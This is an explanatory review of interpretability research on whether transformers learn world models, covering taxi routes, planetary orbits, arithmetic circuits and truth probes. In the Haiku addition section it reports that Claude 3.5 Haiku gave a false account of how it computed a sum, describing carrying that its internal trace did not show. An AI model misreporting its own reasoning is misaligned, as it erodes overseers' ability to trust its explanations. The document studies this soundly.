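The two shortest-path models did badly on everything except the older tests. The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 is harder to judge because the test is strict. If every continuation had the same chance *f* of failing, a score of 0.50 would mean (1 − *f*)³⁰ = 0.50, which gives a failure rate of only about 2.3%. Lowering the probability threshold from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the score to 0.79 and left distinction close to perfect. The shortest-path models did badly on distinction at every threshold.

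Vafa and colleagues also adapted the tests to general-purpose language models, using puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer but scored 0.21 on compression. It often accepted a further statement after one set of clues but rejected it after another set that allowed the same seating plans. This test is also strict, since a model that judged each statement correctly 90% of the time would give matching answers on 82% of statements, and on all five statements in a trial only 37% of the time.

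### The reconstructed map and the detours

The team then tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. They sampled routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and wrote a program to fit them together, which used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a model made an impossible turn. Even the random-walk model's map had streets that ran in a different direction from their labels, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's errors were not simply random.

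The detour test works as it did in Othello, except that the testers make sure the destination is still reachable. The table gives the share of routes that remained valid with adversarial detours, where each replacement is the model's least likely legal turn.

| Turns replaced | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
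| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

A shortest-path ride has about 38 turns on average, so with 1% of turns replaced, roughly 1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32% of rides include a detour. The share of valid routes fell by 33 points, so a single unexpected turn was apparently enough to make almost any route invalid. As tests for a usable map, the legal-move test and the probe both gave false positives for these two models. The probe showed that the current intersection could usually be read from the activations on familiar routes, but it did not test unfamiliar ones.

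The probe gave its highest score to the random-walk model, which was the most robust of the three, but a score unrelated to robustness would also be highest for that model one time in three. The random-walk model also had 39 times as much training data as the shortest-path model, and its training rides included aimless turns like those that detours produce. Either difference could have raised both its probe score and its robustness. Of the other two models, the one with the slightly higher probe score did slightly worse on detours, though the differences are too small to be meaningful.

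### Inside the random-walk model

The strongest reply comes from a study of how the random-walk model represents position, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026). They averaged the model's activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one direction per intersection. To read the taxi's position from an activation, they found the closest direction.

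They then tested whether the model uses these directions. Suppose the taxi is at intersection X, one turn away from its destination, and a different turn leads there from intersection T. The team subtracted X's direction from the activation and added T's:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

The model chose the turn that would have been right at T in 93% of 200 such cases. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in 8% of cases when the team used the directions of random intersections instead. The model also encodes where streets lead. Probes given the activation and a compass direction identified the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even for starting intersections left out of their training. With shuffled targets, they were right 0.03% of the time.

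A separate part of the activation encodes the direction of the destination. When the team removed it, over 99% of turns were still legal, but the model reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%. The ability to make legal turns is therefore partly separate from the ability to reach a destination.

The model makes impossible turns despite having such a good map, and Beckmann and colleagues trace most of these errors to the model losing track of its current intersection. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in activations of 1,600 numbers, so the directions representing them overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, a different one can dominate, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal was weakest late in a ride when the destination was still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of all positions in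 ordinary rides and 5.4% in the rides used for the map test, but they accounted for 57.4% of the impossible turns.

Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. If the model confuses two of them, the next turn is still legal, and the model can often recover its position from earlier points in the ride. Grouping by legal moves, which looked like a weakness in the Othello models, is useful here.

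This also changes how to interpret the compression score. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations after both routes always indicated the correct shared intersection, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Moving the destination further away while keeping the routes fixed reduced the score from 0.983 to 0.167. For this model, the test mostly measured how hard the rest of the ride was. A high score can also be misleading. Early in the training of another model, compression reached 0.40 when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on the streets, because the model gave the same wrong continuations after both routes.

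The explanation is incomplete, because more than a quarter of rides with heavy detours still failed when the team added the correct position to the activation after every turn. This correction raised the share of rides without an impossible turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, but it raised success on heavy detours only from 63.1% to 71.9% and compression only from 0.52 to 0.69.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Vafa and colleagues count a map as recovered only if the model allows exactly the legal continuations after every route, and the random-walk model still fails that standard. The new evidence contradicts their explanation that the model fails because its internal map is incoherent. The reconstructed map showed the model's output errors, which can come from misusing a good internal map.

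### A stricter reading of position

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same measurements on the two shortest-path models and got very different results. They also tested a smaller random-walk model from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025). This model was trained on six passes through the data instead of one. In the table, an intersection counts as reliably read if the method identifies it at least 90% of the time, and as editable if the edit works in more than half of its test cases. The last column gives success with 75% adversarial detours.

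| Model | Intersections reliably read | Intersections editable | Next intersection recovered | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small | 99.7% | 88.5% | 81.9% | 77.5% |

This gap was hard to see in the original probe scores of 91%, 92% and 99%, partly because an average over all positions can hide many intersections that the probe often gets wrong. The reading method also matters. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averaging method. But edits using the probe's directions succeeded in 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages, so the probe was a worse guide to what the model uses despite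 its higher accuracy.

These internal measurements separate the fragile models from the robust ones, but they do not rank the two robust ones correctly. The small model handled detours better than the large one, even though it scored lower on edits and streets. Beckmann and colleagues found that the small model lost its place on 0.56% of steps in difficult rides, compared with 1.52% for the large model. Once a model has a good map, keeping its place reliably seems to matter more than improving the map further.

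They also followed one small model through training. The share of intersections that could be read reliably rose from 71.1% to 97.6% and then 99.6%, while detour success rose from 29.0% to 59.5% and then 77.0%. The two rose together, but almost everything improves during training, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between finished models would be.

To improve the map, Teoh and colleagues trained their model to predict the next turn and also to predict its own next final-layer activation from the current activation and the turn taken. Doing this well requires each activation to summarise what matters about the route so far. Compression rose from 0.65 to 0.71, and with 75% random detours, the share of valid routes rose from 85% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains on both tests from a related method.

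The same experiments give reason to doubt that compression predicts robustness. A model trained to predict several turns ahead also stayed valid in 95% of detour rides, although its compression score was only 0.64. Another method halved the compression score to 0.32 but left the model no less robust than the ordinary one. On the adversarial detours that Beckmann and colleagues used, the advantage of predicting activations almost disappeared, with success rates of 78.5% and 77.5%.

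### Planets without gravity

Testing a model on one task, however hard, may still miss whether it has learned something it can use elsewhere. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues illustrated the problem with astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also applied to other problems. It gives the force between two bodies as

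$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

The team trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planetary positions. Its predictions for new systems had an *R*² above 0.9999. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet doesn't move.

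To find out whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, they adapted it to new tasks. They call this an inductive bias probe, though it reads no activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the data allow several. The test works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which specifies the state behind each input. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
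2. Create many small datasets whose labels depend only on that state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Check whether the predictions follow the state.

When there are only two possible labels, two scores summarise the result:

$$\text{respects state} = P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{same state}),$$

$$\text{distinguishes state} = 1 - P(\text{same prediction} \mid \text{different states}).$$

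Both scores are necessary because a model that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score on the first. For orbits, where states and labels are continuous, the team instead compared the model with an "oracle", a simple learner given the true state. Across 100 datasets, the transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

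Vafa and colleagues prefer this test to reading activations for several reasons. The internals of large models are hard to interpret, and an interpretation may not predict behaviour on new data. Several descriptions of the state may be decodable at once, and an ordinary probe can't show which one the model relies on. A probe's score also depends on how the researcher labels the state, as the Othello work showed when the labels changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". The adaptation test requires only knowing whether two states are the same.

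One weakness of this test is that adapting a model changes its weights, so the result depends on the extra training as well as on what the model had already learned. With 10 examples per dataset, the Othello transformer scored 0.86 for respecting state and 0.36 for distinguishing it, but with 500 the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. An untrained transformer also did at least as well on both scores as the trained one, even though the trained one had evidently learned something useful about the board. A poor score therefore does not prove that a model lacks such knowledge.

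The team's more concrete test was to adapt the orbit model to predict gravitational force. Its force predictions for our own solar system were poor, even after it had seen the true force at 1% of the points. They then adapted it to thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, including

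$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)) \quad \text{and} \quad F \propto \sin\!\left(r + 8569.2 + \frac{1}{m_1}\right).$$

From the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the model might have been unable to work it out from the positions. The team allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the extra training, which determines the part of the formula that stays constant along the orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. In the resulting formula, *m*₁/*e*ʳ, the force correctly weakens with distance, but the formula is still wrong.

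The odd formulas are good evidence that the adapted model did not apply Newton's law. They are weaker evidence that it behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, so large, irregular errors would also produce a different formula each time.

A smaller experiment gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force on it at 10 of them, and asked for the remaining forces. Most of their answers were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, and the test covered only five solar systems. All three models can state Newton's law, so the result shows at most that they failed to recognise where it applied.

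### Changing the coordinates and the memory

The orbit model may have failed partly because of how the team encoded positions. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Before training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant bins, so the model has to learn which positions are close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the released model and found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token vectors with an *R*² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters. Without accurate distances, a model can't compute a force that depends on distance.

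In small experiments on a simple oscillation, they found that the error in this learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

Liu and colleagues then fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up from step to step until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the model to correct for such errors, and its predictions became more accurate than those of the best models using bins.

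Even so, the model did not encode the force accurately. When it had 100 past positions as input, linear probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.9, but they recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998. The model seemed to have found Kepler's solution, fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it. When it had only the latest two positions, the probes recovered the force with an *R*² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

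A standard approximation shows why two positions favour Newton. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is roughly

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf{a}_t, \qquad \mathbf{a}_t = -GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3},$$

where *M* is the mass of the sun. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. With only two positions to go on, the model needs something close to the gravitational acceleration **a** to predict the bend. With 100, it can fit the whole curve instead.

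This shows that a transformer can avoid the failure, but the task was easier than the original one. Each simulation had one planet, and the sun's pull at a given distance was the same in all of them, so the model never had to infer a mass. The force then depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input, and that makes the *R*² of 0.9 unimpressive. The evidence also comes from linear probes, so it does not show that the model uses the force it encodes or could apply it to a new task.

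The results also suggest a milder interpretation of the original failure. A model that represents elliptical orbits has learned a real regularity of planetary motion, which is more than a collection of tricks, even if it can't predict forces. A test for Newton's law alone would miss that knowledge, much as the first linear probes missed the board representation in Othello-GPT.

The ellipse was the better solution for predicting ordinary orbits. Models that saw more past positions made smaller errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise having less effect on a curve fitted to the whole orbit. They speculate that a model based on forces would do better in situations unlike its training data. A planet knocked off course halfway through its orbit would be a good test, because its latest two positions would still determine where it goes next, while an ellipse fitted to its whole history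 would be wrong.

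## How language models add numbers

The orbit model could predict where a planet would go without using the law of gravity. Similarly, a model that answers 254 to "87+167=" may have used any of several methods.

A model that correctly answers 87 + 167 may have memorised the sum. There are 301 × 301 = 90,601 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 300, which a large model could conceivably store. The model may instead carry digits, as in schoolbook addition, moving a 1 to the tens column because 7 + 7 = 14. Or it may combine many heuristics. For example, two odd numbers have an even sum, and a number near 90 plus a number near 170 is about 260. Neither heuristic gives the exact answer, but enough of them together rule out every answer except 254.

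These methods should produce different mistakes on unfamiliar numbers.

| Method | Likely mistakes on 87 + 167 | Much longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | No particular pattern | Fails |
| Carrying | 244, from a lost carry | Works as long as no carry goes missing |
| Bundle of heuristics | A number that fits most of the rules, such as 244, 259 or 264 | Fails where the rules run out |

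A single answer of 244 could come from either carrying or heuristics, but a large set of errors can show which one a model uses. A lost carry always makes the answer too small, and it can happen only when the sum requires a carry. Heuristics can give an answer that is ten too high or ten too low, whether or not the sum requires a carry.

### Finding the circuit

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four open models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They used the four basic operations on whole numbers from 0 to 300, and kept only problems with single-token answers, so that the model has to produce the whole answer in one step. Their most detailed results are for Llama 3 8B, which got 97% of the additions right.

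To find the circuit, the researchers took problems that the model solved correctly, such as 226 − 68, and replaced the output of one component with its output on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17. A component mattered if this lowered the probability of the correct answer, 158, or raised the probability of 38, the answer to the unrelated problem. For addition, a circuit with six attention heads was enough. The most important heads copy the two numbers and the plus sign to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. A linear probe could extract the answer accurately only from about layer 16 onwards.

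They then kept the circuit intact and replaced the output of everything else with its average over all problems. Let *S* be the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any token. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{S_{\text{circuit}} - S_{\text{nothing}}}{S_{\text{whole model}} - S_{\text{nothing}}},$$

where "nothing" means that every component has its average output. If *S* is 1.0 for the whole model, 0.2 for nothing and 0.9 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88. The real figure was 0.97 for addition and averaged 0.96 over the four operations. So the team had found the right components, though this figure doesn't show what the components do.

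Within the later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. When the team plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, many showed a recognisable pattern. They sorted the patterns into five types:

- **Range:** one of the numbers or the answer lies in a certain interval, such as 150 to 180.
- **Remainder:** one of them leaves a certain remainder, for example 2 when divided by 5.
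- **Digit pattern:** one of them has certain digits in certain places, such as a 6 in the tens.
- **Identical numbers:** the two numbers are the same.
- **Several results:** the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers. This type occurs only in division.

A program then matched neurons to rules. If a rule covers 1,000 problems, for example, the program takes the 1,000 problems that the neuron responds to most strongly and accepts the match if the two sets overlap by at least 60%. It matched 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation. The standard is fairly loose, since a neuron can match a rule without responding to many of the problems the rule covers.

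### A vote on 87 + 167

One neuron in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B responds to sums in roughly the 250s and raises the scores of the tokens from 250 to 259. Another, in layer 17, responds to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, such as 87 and 167. The sum of two such numbers must leave a remainder of 4, so later neurons could use this information, although the layer 17 neuron doesn't indicate the answer directly.

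The table shows how such rules could combine. Nikankin and colleagues found rules of these types, but the number of votes is invented.

| Rule | 244 | 249 | 254 | 259 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum is in the 250s | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum is between 230 and 260 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **5** | **4** | **2** |

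The correct answer scores highest although no single rule identifies it. If the first rule fails to fire, 254 ties with 244 and 234, so the model could easily be off by exactly ten.

### Switching the rules off

To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons matched to each rule in turn. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. For most rules, it fell less on other problems. They expected only a partial loss, because some neurons don't respond to many of the problems their rule covers and because other rules still contribute to the right answer.

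In a second test, the researchers identified the rules that apply to a single problem and switched off the neurons that best matched those rules. This reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, even at the earliest stage of training at which the model could do arithmetic well, which suggests that the rules didn't replace an earlier method.

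These experiments are good evidence that the neurons contribute to the answers roughly when their rules apply, but they don't show how accurate the model would be if each neuron followed its rule exactly. The 96% measures how well the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and the 91% is the share of neurons that match a rule. A more direct test would replace the neurons with their rules and count the correct answers, as researchers did with decision trees in Othello-GPT.

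The account also doesn't explain well which problems the model gets wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solved with 50 that it didn't. The failed problems had more matching neurons on average, not fewer as the researchers had suspected. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly smaller on the failed problems, but this nearly restates that the model got them wrong and doesn't explain why the contribution was smaller.

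### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the activation for a number *a* is close to a linear combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

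Each pair of cosine and sine gives a position on a dial with *T* hours. Together with the straight-line term *a*, the positions form a kind of helix. Take 36 + 59. On the ten-hour dial, moving 9 hours on from 6 leads past the top to 5, the last digit of the sum. On the hundred-hour dial, moving 59 hours on from 36 leads to 95. A network could calculate the new positions with identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

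Several dials are useful because activations are imprecise. On the hundred-hour dial, 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on the ten-hour dial they are 36 degrees apart and on the two-hour dial they are opposite each other. Adding along a straight line would be much less reliable. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers with an *R*² of 0.997, but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right.

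One test of whether GPT-J uses the helix was to run it on a sum with the wrong first number, then replace that number's activation with the correct number's activation or a fitted approximation of it. The real activation raised the score of the correct answer by up to 8.34. A helix with nine terms raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with nine terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no real effect, so the method does not work with arbitrary labels.

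They call the proposed procedure the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the final position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the trigonometric step that would combine the two helices. The helix for the sum fit Llama 3.1 8B less well, and that model may also use other methods.

GPT-J got 19.5% of the sums wrong, and more than half of its wrong answers were numbers. Of these numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too small and 27.9% were ten too large. If lost carries caused the answers that were ten too small, those answers should come mostly from sums whose units digits add up to ten or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant tendency for them to do so. This counts against the idea that GPT-J adds by carrying, but it doesn't favour the dials explanation over the votes explanation,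 since both would explain why GPT-J often misses by ten.

The method also seems to work less well on larger numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of these two-digit sums right, but only 23% of the additions that Nikankin and colleagues took from the range 0 to 300. The prompts were different, which may explain part of the gap. But GPT-J also represents three-digit numbers differently from two-digit ones, so a method it learned for two-digit numbers may not work on three-digit ones.

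### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out the last digit exactly, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

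If the last digit is right, this method gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. A slightly worse estimate makes the answer wrong by exactly ten, which was GPT-J's most common mistake.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing them. The self-report was a false positive for carrying, and checking more sums would not have exposed the error because the answers were right. Anthropic's method captures only part of the computation and can introduce artefacts, so the trace doesn't rule out some carrying elsewhere in the network.

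The part of the network that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one of them, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This is better evidence that the model grasps addition than another correct sum would be, because the model had to recognise that the text called for adding.

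### One mechanism or several?

These accounts overlap considerably. Even numbers recur every two numbers and numbers ending in 5 recur every ten, so a neuron that detects either property could be responding to a position on a dial. Range rules depend on a number's rough size, which the straight-line term and the hundred-hour dial provide. The model may therefore store numbers as a helix, and the heuristics may describe the neurons that respond to it. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the periodic features described in earlier work as one part of a larger mechanism.

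But the accounts differ in some ways. In the Clock algorithm, the model builds a single representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, whereas independent votes don't require this step. The evidence for a helix representing the sum is strong in GPT-J but weaker in the Llama family, which Nikankin and colleagues used for most of their work. Some parts of Haiku respond to sums that begin with particular digits, a pattern that a few periodic functions describe badly. Different models may well add in different ways.

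Conflicting explanations can also pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the team could check every possible circuit.

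Researchers found 85 circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for where in the network each might be running. Both algorithms passed every intervention test, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the activations. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

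Many procedures agree on every input to XOR because there are only four. Addition of numbers from 0 to 300 has more than 90,000 possible inputs, which should rule out many more procedures. Training a network on several functions at once also reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. But larger networks had far more explanations, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

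On one view, two explanations conflict only if they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail. By that standard, the dials and the neurons that read them can both be real. When explanations do conflict, one practical response is to prefer the one that better predicts what the model does.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, compared explanations in this way. They asked seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models which of two quantities is larger. The correct method is to convert both to the same unit. For quantities with numbers *r*₁ and *r*₂ and units of size *s*₁ and *s*₂, the answer depends on the sign of

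$$\log r_1 - \log r_2 + \log s_1 - \log s_2.$$

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the lengths in metres is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger. A model could also rely on two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, but here they disagree because 110 is the larger number and the metre is the larger unit.

All the models became less accurate as the two quantities got closer. For each candidate explanation, the team fitted a linear formula that predicts how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other, and tested it on new comparisons. The table gives the *R*² of these predictions for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the near-ties, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

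| Information used to predict the model's preference | All comparisons | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| True difference after conversion | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Size of each quantity on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

Across all comparisons, conversion looks like a reasonable explanation because the rough cues usually point to the right answer. Near-ties help distinguish conversion from reliance on those cues. In near-ties, exact differences between the numbers and between the units predict almost nothing, so treating numbers and units separately isn't enough to explain the model's preferences, and the rough yes-or-no form of the cues also matters.

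Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They steered the answers more reliably by changing what seemed to encode the differences in number and unit than by changing what seemed to encode the converted sizes. The second intervention still worked better than chance, so the models may do some conversion as well. The researchers do not claim to have ruled out other mechanisms, but their near-ties test compares rival explanations on the cases where the model often goes wrong, which most of the studies of addition do not do.

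### Do heuristics count against understanding?

A model that adds by heuristics might still understand addition, because a set of heuristics can be correct over a whole domain. For example, combining the exact last digit of a sum with an estimate less than 5 away from the sum always gives the right answer. The Othello-GPT model trained on random games almost never picks an illegal move, although much of its calculation seems to consist of local rules.

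It also matters whether the rules are true. An odd number plus an even number is always odd because of how addition works. The word-overlap shortcut in language tests can fail, because a sentence can reuse the words of another without following from it. The cue "the larger number is the larger quantity" can also fail, and a model that relies on it will wrongly judge 110 cm to be longer than 1.2 m.

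People also use heuristics when they add, and few would say this shows they can't add. A shopper may estimate a total and check only the last digit, and even the carrying method taught in school relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums.

The better argument against these models understanding addition is that their rules may not extend to larger numbers. Carrying repeats one small step, so someone who can add three-digit numbers on paper can add thirty-digit ones. A rule about sums in the 250s doesn't help with sums near 2,500 or 25 million. Llama 3 8B's 97% accuracy and mostly sensible rules support a fairly strong claim that it understands addition for numbers up to 300, but they provide little support for that claim about whole numbers in general.

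Knowing the method can also show where it will fail. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) worked out the algorithm that a transformer used for addition. This let them identify a rare case in which the model does badly and explain why.

### Long sums

Carrying is hard for a language model because carries move from right to left, while the model writes from left to right. For example, 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, but 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. Here, changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer, so a model that writes the answer straight away must work out all the carries before it writes the first digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) gives this mismatch as the reason language models have trouble adding large numbers or many numbers, which sometimes persists even after further training.

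The single-step methods described above cannot solve this problem alone, because they work on numbers that fit in one token and a long number takes up several. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model such as Gemma 2 9B, which represents each digit as a separate token, must use some additional method even for short numbers.

None of these studies measured how well the leading models of late 2026 add long numbers unaided. Those models can often avoid the difficulty by writing out the columns from right to left before they answer, or by running a short program. With a program, adding two 100-digit numbers is easy as long as the model copies the digits correctly. A correct answer is then good evidence that the model and the program together can add, but little evidence of whether the model could do so alone.

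## Truth probes and models that seem to know more than they say

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a correct sum but a wrong account of how it had calculated it. In other cases, a model gives the wrong answer while a probe recovers the right one from the model's activations. The probe may be computing something that the model never computes, so its success does not show that the model knew the answer and failed to express it. Much of the early work on this problem came from attempts to build a lie detector.

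### Probes for true and false

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to predict from a model's activations whether statements such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat" were true. These probes did well even on topics left out of their training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B and got accuracies between 69% and 97%, depending on the topic and layer.

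The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

A score below chance suggests that the probes had detected a feature that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Word association would fit this pattern, because "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false sentence "Paris is not in France" as in the true sentence "Paris is in France".

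Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no truth labels. It takes a statement and its negation and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that add up to 1 and lie far apart, by minimising

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

They reported accuracies above 80% on many datasets. But a probe can score very well on this measure by giving 0.97 to every plain sentence and 0.03 to every negated one, regardless of content. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly that at the last layer of LLaMA 30B, and the probes' accuracy across layers was between 50% and 57%.

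Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that fixing negation would not be enough. Researchers can train probes only on sentences they can label with confidence, and nearly all the true ones are commonly believed, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would pass the same tests as a probe for "true". Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, add that a probe could hardly distinguish a belief from something a model merely accepts for the task at hand.

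### A truth direction in larger models

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, obtained better results with Llama-2 and very simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Their preferred probe is the difference between two averages:

$$\theta = \text{mean activation of true statements} - \text{mean activation of false statements}.$$

In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, but only when the training data included both "larger than" and "smaller than". *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which compares published probes with classifiers that use only the wording, reports that probes trained only on "larger than" were 7% accurate on "smaller than" in the 13B model and 55% accurate in the 70B model. The wording classifier scored 0%, presumably because the number words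 that make a "larger than" statement true make a "smaller than" statement false.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes merely detected likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", France is the most likely country, even though it makes the sentence false. A probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on sets of such sentences, so likelihood alone can't explain the truth probes' success.

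To test whether the model uses the direction, they gave it labelled examples and asked it to label a further statement TRUE or FALSE. They added θ to the activations for false statements and measured

$$\text{effect} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}},$$

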